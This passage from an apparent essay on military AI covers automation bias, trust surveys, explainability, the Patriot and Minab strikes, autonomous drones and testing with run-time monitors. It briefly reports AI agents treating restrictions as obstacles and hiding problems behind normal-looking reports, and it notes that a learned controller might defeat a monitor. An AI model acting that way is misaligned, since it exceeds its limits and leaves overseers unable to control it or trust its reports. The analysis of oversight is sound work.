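Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

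However, these figures count changes of answer both for better and for worse. The people at 16 percent may have judged the advice well, or they may have ignored more of it. Some evidence favours the first explanation. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, those with more background in AI used its advice more accurately, with accuracy rising from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. But the study had few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly. It also measured general knowledge of AI, not knowledge of how a particular program fails.

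In May 2025 researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 civilians from the first survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. For only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for skill in the practice rounds and other differences.

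Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this large gap, though they say they cannot prove it. The civilians had taken part three years earlier, when far fewer people had used AI tools, and people who choose a military academy may differ from other students before they arrive. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, so it does not show whether cadets would notice an enemy aircraft that the machine had missed.

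The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the civilians did, in 44.4 percent of trials against 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate how much either group distrusted the AI. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, which is close to that total, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

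Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5 percent, against 4.6 percent for a source still in testing). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and outside the laboratory it would usually be sensible to trust a tested system more. But in the experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets were responding to a claim that carried no information. An army that still describes a system as extensively tested after an update will mislead the people who pay attention to testing.

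Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators may therefore be least prepared for a machine to change after it has performed well for a long time.

Real incidents are harder to classify than experimental trials. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting a machine, because the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, attributes the shootdown to overconfidence in Aegis and a poor interface. Both could be partly right, since a crew can have great faith in a system overall and still disregard a crucial output.

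### What officers say they trust

Senior officers have more influence than cadets over which systems an army adopts. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read several descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied randomly in nine ways, including the system's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed.

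On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers preferred systems that shared control with a person (0.68) to fully autonomous ones (0.59). Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest. International regulation raised trust by 0.09, while use of the same technology by China or Russia had no clear effect.

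These officers' trust in AI responded to things that ought to affect it, and they were not naively enthusiastic. But the survey questions stated how precise the system was and how many civilians would die, and a commander who uses a learning system in a new city has to decide without those numbers. The ratings also don't show how an officer would act under pressure. One respondent wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", an attitude that by definition no improvement in the machine could change.

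The American military has studied trust less than its importance would suggest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched descriptions of US military research and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 components related to autonomy and 11 of 287 related to AI. This is a crude measure, because a project on reliability may bear on trust without using the word. But CSET offers a plausible explanation for the low counts, which is that trust is hard to measure, so engineers try to "build trust into the system" by making it more reliable and transparent.

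CSET also says that learning could raise or lower trust. People tend to overtrust complex systems, and more sophisticated machines may make this worse. A machine that adapts and behaves unexpectedly may instead lose its team's trust, as Heather Roff and David Danks have argued. More experiments would help to settle this, but much of the literature consists of argument. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 articles relevant to trust in autonomous weapons and classed more than half as position papers and only three as surveys.

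Military programmes also sometimes aim to raise trust when they should aim to calibrate it, since more trust is an improvement only if people trusted the machine too little to begin with. The manager of the programme behind the AlphaDogfight Trials said the contest was "all about increasing trust in AI". The programme later measured pilots' trust during flights.

### Do explanations help?

If people misjudge a machine because they cannot see why it acts as it does, explanations should help. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was the best-known attempt to provide them. It aimed to make models easier to explain without making them much less accurate, and to help people understand, manage and "appropriately trust" them. The programme's own retrospective reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations, and that explanations were particularly useful when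 the system was wrong. It also reported that the effort of interpreting explanations could make people perform worse.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. Gagan Bansal, who led the Marvin experiment, ran another with colleagues for *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), in which people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the teams' overall performance. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

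So an explanation can improve a person's understanding of a machine and still make her worse at catching its errors. A plausible explanation lowers the error rate she believes the machine has, whatever the true rate is, and so makes her less likely to check. But some explanations also make checking easier, and the reliance rule suggests that these might do better. Suppose a program labels a vehicle as a tank and marks where it detects the gun barrel. An analyst can quickly look at that spot. If this cuts the cost of a check from 20 to 5, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.5 percent, so she should check even when the program is wrong only 1 percent of the time.

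Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found some support for this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). People had to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to verify, as in hard mazes. But anyone can confirm a maze's exit, while an explanation of why a man on a roof looks like a sniper may give an analyst nothing she can check.

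Some common kinds of explanation do not make even an obvious error easier to spot. Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a program produced heat maps showing which parts of a photograph of a dog had influenced its answer. The map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". An analyst who saw only one map might well conclude that the program had used the right part of the photograph.

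### Machines that report their own confidence

A machine could instead report how likely each output is to be right, so that people know which ones to check. Suppose that after an update, 50 of a program's next 1,000 outputs are wrong. With the costs used above, relying on all of them costs 50,000 and checking all of them costs 20,000. If the program marks 100 outputs as doubtful and these include 45 of the errors, the analyst can check only those 100. The checks cost 2,000 and the five errors she misses cost 5,000, for a total of 7,000.

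But the program's reports of doubt also depend on its training, so they too can fail in new conditions. If the 100 doubtful outputs include only 10 of the 50 errors, the same policy costs 42,000, more than twice as much as checking everything. The analyst cannot tell this from the reports. She now has to calibrate her trust in the reports as well as in the program, and in the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, better-calibrated confidence did not always help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

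People also have to be able to do something useful with a warning. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), had people guess from census data whether someone had a high income. Showing the AI's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was likely to be right, but did not make the joint decisions of person and AI more accurate. A warning adds little if the person and the machine find the same cases difficult. It should be more useful to an analyst who can request another photograph or ask someone on the ground.

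### Opening the black box

Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry, argue that armed forces need to see how the systems they buy work. Companies often keep their methods secret to protect their competitive position, so Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest that trusted government partners could inspect a product under strict contracts while it stays closed to the general market. They also want armed forces to employ enough experts of their own to interpret the findings.

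They acknowledge a weakness in their case, which is that explainability often gets worse when the data shift away from the training data, even in fairly narrow tasks such as recognising objects. An explanation may therefore be least dependable in new terrain, where the operator most needs it.

Wood doubts that explanations will help operators much. Nobody is there to read them while a fully autonomous weapon is operating, and a list made beforehand of everything that might influence the weapon would either be too long to use or omit something important. When a person is in or on the loop, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and there may be no time for a long one. Wood also fears that explainability will become a "check box". Commanders might assume that anyone can operate an explainable system, and stop insisting on operators who know that particular system well.

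Wood would rely instead on a handler's familiarity with the machine, and uses the family dog, Buddy, to show why a written explanation cannot replace it. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, including one for when Buddy suspects there is food nearby and another for when he knows there is. A written guide might say that the second kind is faster and more frantic, but that description only makes sense to someone who knows how Buddy normally sniffs.

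Wood disagrees with Lindelauf and Meerveld less than their titles suggest. Wood accepts that explanations are valuable to the engineers who design systems and work out what went wrong with them, and most of what Lindelauf and Meerveld propose is access for such experts. They differ mainly over how much explanation the operator should get. Wood's case against giving her explanations is strong for a machine she has known for years, but weaker just after a large update, when the machine is unfamiliar to her again. Engineers who have examined the new version may not be able to tell her everything it will do, but they can tell her what they changed and which outputs to check first.

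## Human supervision under limits of time and attention

Knowing which outputs to check helps an operator only if she has time to check them and can still change what happens next. Armed forces often promise that a person will supervise any machine whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. That person can restore control only if she notices that something is going wrong, understands the problem, decides what to do in time, and has a way to act on her decision.

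Small weaknesses in these steps multiply. Suppose a supervisor gets through each step nine times out of ten, provided she got through the ones before it. The share of errors she stops is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

and about a third get past her, although she is good at every part of the job. If she notices only one error in ten, she cannot stop more than one in ten, however well she handles the rest.

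### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

Designers of rule-based machines can list the faults they expect and attach an alarm to each. They cannot do this for unspecified behaviour, which often looks like competent work. To its supervisor, a drone flying steadily towards a school bus that it has misclassified as a troop carrier looks the same as one flying towards a real troop carrier. Such behaviour is even harder to notice when there is a lot of activity to monitor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, exchanged a message or file roughly every six seconds for about five days.

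A supervisor who notices something odd has to tell a mistake from a good move she had not thought of. If a drone suddenly leaves its route, it may have detected a missile launcher or misread a shadow. If the drone learned its behavior through training, she has no written rules to consult and can rely only on her mental model of the drone.

Unfamiliar behaviour also takes longer to think about, and time may already be short. A supervisor who watches ten drones in turn, for five seconds each, returns to each one every 50 seconds. If a drone goes wrong at a random moment, she will take about 20 seconds on average to look at it. At 30 metres a second, it will have flown about 600 metres before she starts to work out what it is doing.

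A human supervisor needs a working link to the machine to intervene. Armies put targeting software on drones partly because jamming cuts that link, so the software matters most when nobody can call the drone back. Even with a link, another written instruction may not stop an agent that treats restrictions as obstacles, as several did in 2026. Cutting the agent's network connection is more likely to work, if someone can still do it.

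### The ironies of automation

People were bad at supervising machines long before machines could learn. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why, focusing on chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually include stepping in when something goes wrong.

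Supervisors have to watch the system, but people cannot do this for long. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

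Stepping in takes skill, which fades without practice. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again by the time she has to take over, just when the plant is behaving strangely and needs an expert. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would never acquire. The same could happen in intelligence work. An analyst who spent ten years finding launchers in photographs may sense that a program's suggestion is odd, while a recruit who has only ever reviewed suggestions has much less to compare it with.

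A person who only monitors also loses track of the present situation. Someone running a process by hand knows what it has been doing and what she was about to do next. Plant operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to gain this knowledge. If an alarm sounds after hours of quiet, the monitor has to act without it or take minutes to acquire it. Later researchers called this a loss of situation awareness.

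The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to judge them.

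That argument concerned computers that follow fully specified rules, so an engineer could at least check their decisions against the rules afterwards. Learning systems do not allow even that check. They may also go against Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. She warned that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. A language-model agent similarly hides a problem when it works around an obstacle, finishes the task and submits a normal-looking report.

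Not all of this applies to targeting. The half-hour limit applies to people waiting for something rare, but an officer who approves strikes one after another has too much to do, so her problems are more likely to be haste and automation bias. The loss of skill and the difficulty of checking a faster decision-maker affect her just as much.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training should teach general strategies rather than set responses. She added that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. She did not think a person could help with failures that unfold within seconds. Those need a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are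 unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three airmen aboard. Patriot followed written rules rather than learning from data, so the shootdowns are a useful baseline for how badly human supervision can fail before learning makes the task harder.

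The fullest account is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. According to Hawley, the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are more ambiguous.

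When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews faced ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. The Army was very pleased with how automatic mode performed and began to rely on it. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers but persuaded nobody. A specialist on the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

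Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. Commanders then wanted a second check before any further launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but had crews keep their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Some days later, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and its seeker found the F-18 instead.

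People at battalion headquarters had noticed the track, and operators could still abort a Patriot missile in flight, so two of the conditions for control were met. Understanding was missing, because the officer either did not know what the order would do in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and had very little time to find out. Commanders had introduced the standby rule to give people more control, but under it the order to get ready caused the system to fire.

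An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, because crews had acted as their training and commanders encouraged them to. The general who asked for help afterwards described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if a person is sitting at the controls.

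The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to the decision to fire, and taught crews to question how the system classified a track. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

Training was too short and relied on rote drills, and soldiers moved to other posts before they became good at the job. These problems account for much of what went wrong, and an army can fix them, so the shootdowns do not show that supervision is hopeless. Hawley also supports automatic operation against a mass ballistic missile attack, where a supervisor who holds the system back too much could get people killed.

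Still, an instructor could have explained in one sentence the fatal rule that a launcher in automatic mode will fire when it becomes ready. A crew supervising a trained controller might need to know something equally important that nobody has ever put into words.

### A thousand targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that forces using the Maven targeting system struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. At that rate, one person reviewing every target as it came up would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten people working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target.

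These figures only illustrate the scale, because the United States has not published how many people reviewed targets. They also measure the pace of strikes rather than of reviews. Staff may have examined many of the targets weeks before the war, particularly fixed sites such as bases.

A slower review of one hour per target would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 targets, or 125 people each working an eight-hour shift. Trained reviewers are scarce, but a large military could find 125 of them if it wanted to, or strike fewer targets per day. The time available to a supervisor therefore depends partly on decisions about staffing and pace, which is why some proposals would set a minimum review time.

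More time will not help if the reviewer spends it looking at the same bad information. This seems to have been a large part of what went wrong at Minab.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to Bloomberg, which investigated the strike and spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

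Those officials blamed a combination of flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) reports all four causes, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, misleadingly mentions only AI.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, summarised American press reports on the Pentagon inquiry into the strike on an Iranian primary school. The United States had listed the site as military years earlier, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts spotted the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

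Somebody had noticed the problem almost seven years before the strike, but the warning apparently never reached the people who could have acted on it. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, each side thought the other was responsible for checking the information.

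The role of the software remains in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Both can be true, and neither establishes how carefully anyone checked the target. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that within a month of the strike, a Ukrainian drone developer was calling it an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer made that judgment with very little public evidence available.

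The official findings might settle some of this. An investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released the results by 26 November.

No published account shows that anything Maven learned in training caused the strike. The software may have just passed on an old database entry, as an ordinary filing system would. There is better evidence that people misunderstood what Maven checked, since some relied on it for a check that its maker says it was not responsible for. That mistake is easier to make with a learning system, because users cannot read a list of what it checks, but it can also happen with software that does not learn.

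### Drones that nobody could call back

Central Command's staff could have stopped the Minab strike if they had known what the site was. In two cases from Ukraine, people apparently launched drones with no means of stopping them.

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) revealed the earlier case on 10 June. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the magazine about a one-off test two years before, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which they searched an area and attacked whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video". Pilots later sent other drones to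 inspect the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck."

The account is plausible, but its only source is Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine does not use weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Kokhanovskyy also said that after a launch "we know everything will be dead", which is hard to reconcile with ten drones destroying one truck and killing a couple of soldiers. There may have been little else to hit, or most of the drones may have missed, but nobody can tell without video. Small Wars Journal warns that such drones may leave almost nothing for an investigator to examine, so people may be unable to supervise them even in retrospect.

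The second case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна (2026) reported the attack the same day in *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені*, when the toll was then two dead and nine injured. The claim that the drone was autonomous came seven weeks later, in a New York Times investigation.

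The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials and on experts who had examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons for thinking that no operator was in control. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia held unencrypted terrain images and code that, they said, showed which types of target it had learned to recognise.

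This is strong evidence that Russia is using drones without an operator link. The evidence is slightly weaker for this particular drone, because the Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones and their article does not show this one's wreckage. Nearly all of the technical evidence also comes from one side in the war, although Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

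Learned targeting may not have caused these deaths. Operators had sent the drone towards that petrol station, where it was apparently supposed to pick out propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and exploded near people. This was a navigation failure, and a drone with a human pilot might also have hit the building. If everything had worked, the drone would have struck propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, which could easily have killed more people. The lack of a link to the drone mattered only in that nobody could see the people nearby or turn it away.

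### Supervision before launch

If people cannot supervise a weapon in flight, they may be able to supervise it while planning the attack. Planners can limit where and for how long the weapon operates, and which types of target it may attack. They can consult maps and colleagues, and they usually have hours rather than seconds to decide. They also avoid the problems that Bainbridge and Hawley described, because they do not have to stay vigilant at a screen or suddenly take over in an emergency.

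Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that weapons which choose their own targets may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace. But Ramos argues that they cannot replace human judgement in close combat on the ground, where a person at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot.

Ramos's experience is also a reason not to idealise that judgement. In 2009 radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in the same place, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. The enemy was not there, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but still wants a person to decide.

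The main objection to advance limits is that they assume the system will behave predictably within them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, writes that the operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone "selected a target category, not a victim." Once jamming cuts the link, the operators can no longer affect the attack, and they may never find out what the drone detected. The drone was trained to recognise a type of target, without any data on the actual target or the people standing beside it.

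The objection is weak against physical limits, such as a small fuel tank, but much stronger against limits on target type, because the drone learned to recognise targets in training. Telling the drone to attack only tanks therefore adds no independent protection if it mistakes a tractor for a tank.

A planner can sometimes manage without knowing how often a system will mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. Suppose she sends ten drones into an area for half an hour, where they inspect every vehicle. Each drone can attack only once. In tests elsewhere, the drones mistook 1 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones.

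| Area | Civilian vehicles | Mistaken for targets at 1% | Most that ten drones could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty farmland | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| City district | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

On the farmland, she can assume the worst about the drones' recognition and still know that they will hit at most one civilian vehicle. If the military gain justifies that risk, her decision to attack does not depend on whether the 1 percent error rate is accurate. In the city, even a 1 percent error rate would lead to about ten mistaken targets, enough to use up every drone. To justify sending them, she would need a far lower error rate and good reason to think that it holds in that city on that day.

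Limits set in advance therefore work best in areas where there is almost nobody to protect. Even on empty farmland at the front, though, soldiers may be trying to surrender, and a drone that attacks everything it sees will attack them too. Such limits are much less effective in cities. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators had chosen both a place and a type of target, and three people still died.

The planner also needs an up-to-date view of the area. At Minab, people had chosen a specific site, and there had been years in which to correct the old military listing. More planning time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent picture.

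An army could combine the two kinds of supervision by setting limits in advance, keeping a person watching for as long as the link lasts, and having the drone turn back when the link fails. That would follow Bainbridge's advice to use an automatic response when people cannot react in time. But it would let the enemy send every drone home by jamming its link, and armies want autonomous drones largely so that attacks can continue despite jamming.

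## Testing systems that learn

A planner who expects drones to mistake 1 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones is relying on tests that other people ran earlier, often somewhere else. Lawyers who review a new weapon rely on such tests too. Armed forces call this work test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testers run the system and record what it does, and evaluators work out what the results mean for its users. Verification compares the system with its written requirements, while validation compares it with what its users need. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) express the difference as two questions: "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" A drone that recognises 95 percent of tanks in clear weather, as its contract requires, passes verification, but it fails validation if the army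 needs it for snowy nights.

### Why older methods fall short

Testers cannot try a system in every situation it might face. If a drone's behaviour depends on only twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether the sun is low and whether the target is moving, those conditions can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. At ten minutes per flight, trying each combination once would take about 20 years of non-stop flying.

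Testers of ordinary weapons take shortcuts. They fly an aircraft at 10,000 and 20,000 feet and assume that its performance at 15,000 feet falls in between, because the physics changes smoothly with height. They also know where it stops changing smoothly, for instance near the speed of sound. If there are twenty yes-or-no conditions to test, eight well-chosen flights can cover every combination of settings for any two of them, which works well if most faults need only one or two conditions to appear.

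Both shortcuts are unsafe for machine learning, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A tiny change in the input can sharply change the output, and bad results may be scattered throughout the range of conditions, not just at its edges. Usually no theory predicts where they are. The eight flights are also a poor test, because any five yes-or-no conditions have 32 possible combinations and the flights can cover at most eight of them. If a fault appears in only one of those combinations, and nobody knows which, the flights will miss it at least three times out of four.

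The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Sampling may still work for the average, but testers have to search deliberately for the worst case. A program might alter a simulated scene slightly, check whether the drone's output got worse, and keep making changes in that direction until the drone fails. This finds faults much faster than random trials, but if it finds none, there may still be faults in scenes it didn't test. The method also requires a simulator that testers have good reason to trust.

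Testers can also measure the wrong thing. The guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical weapons detector whose maker earns a bonus if it catches every attack. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector constantly raises false alarms. Soldiers can't use it, even though it would pass a test that counted only missed attacks.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving gives

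*p* ≈ 3/*n*

which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rates that testers can rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. Civil aviation has a far stricter standard for the worst failures, which Hobbs and colleagues give as less than one per billion flight hours. Showing this through flight tests alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers instead show it by analysing the design and the failure rates of its parts, but a neural network has no parts that they can analyse in this way.

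The bound applies only to the version tested. Strictly speaking, testers have to start the count again after every update. The old trials still provide some evidence if the change was small, but nobody has a formula for how much, because retraining on one task can alter behaviour on others. A service that updated its drones every month would need about 100 clean trials a day to keep showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Simulation makes that many trials feasible, provided the simulator is accurate. A system that learns continuously changes even during the trials.

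Moving to a new theatre weakens the bound on the system's failure rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 trials without a failure took place in snow. For snow alone, testers can rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. If the army then deploys somewhere with snow on half of its missions, the bound on the overall failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent.

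Testing is even less reliable against an enemy who adapts, because random trials only show how often a drone fails when situations arise by chance. A drone that fails in one situation out of 10,000 has a 74 percent chance of getting through 3,000 random trials without a failure. If the enemy discovers that situation, such as a certain pattern painted on a roof, they can paint the pattern on every roof. The drone will then fail almost every time, even though the drone itself hasn't changed.

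Trials also provide less evidence when they resemble one another. If testers run a drone 100 times through each of 30 simulated streets, they will have 3,000 results but may learn little more than they would from one run through each street.

### A monitor that can overrule the controller

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, the F-16's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

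Hobbs and colleagues use this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over when the main controller is about to leave safe limits. The ground-collision system did not need to know that the pilot was unconscious. It would have done the same for a pilot who had misread a dial, or for a neural network. With a learned controller, the process goes like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a hard left turn.
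2. The monitor takes the aircraft's position and speed and predicts where it would go if it carried out the command and a simple fallback manoeuvre then took over.
3. The monitor compares that path with the safe limits, for example a minimum height or a distance of 30 metres from the lead aircraft.
4. If the path stays within the limits and ends somewhere the aircraft can remain safely, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback flies the aircraft until it is safe to hand back control.

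The monitor has to predict because a vehicle can be within its limits but already unable to stay within them. A robot truck travelling at speed *v* and braking at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 20 metres a second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. If the truck is 30 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback might end with it flying in a level circle.

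Engineers can verify the monitor and the fallback without knowing how the learned controller works, and they do not have to repeat that work when the controller changes. An air force could install another company's software in a drone and keep the same assurance that the drone will not hit the ground. Test flights with the old software, however many, could not provide that assurance about the new software.

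Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a gentler version on the X-62A, an F-16 that the U.S. Air Force has modified to test experimental flight software. Their system does not switch abruptly to the fallback but blends it with what the pilot wants:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break limits on height, acceleration and area. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, though it bobbed up and down near the limits while the pilot kept trying to cross them. The aircraft did exceed the acceleration limit by fractions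 of a g, because the designers had used a simplified model of how the jet responds to commands.

This is good evidence that a monitor can keep a real fighter within limits when someone is deliberately trying to break them. The evidence covers only human pilots, but the method does not depend on who gives the commands. It should therefore also work with a learned controller, unless the controller finds some rapid sequence of commands that no pilot would have tried.

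### What a monitor cannot check

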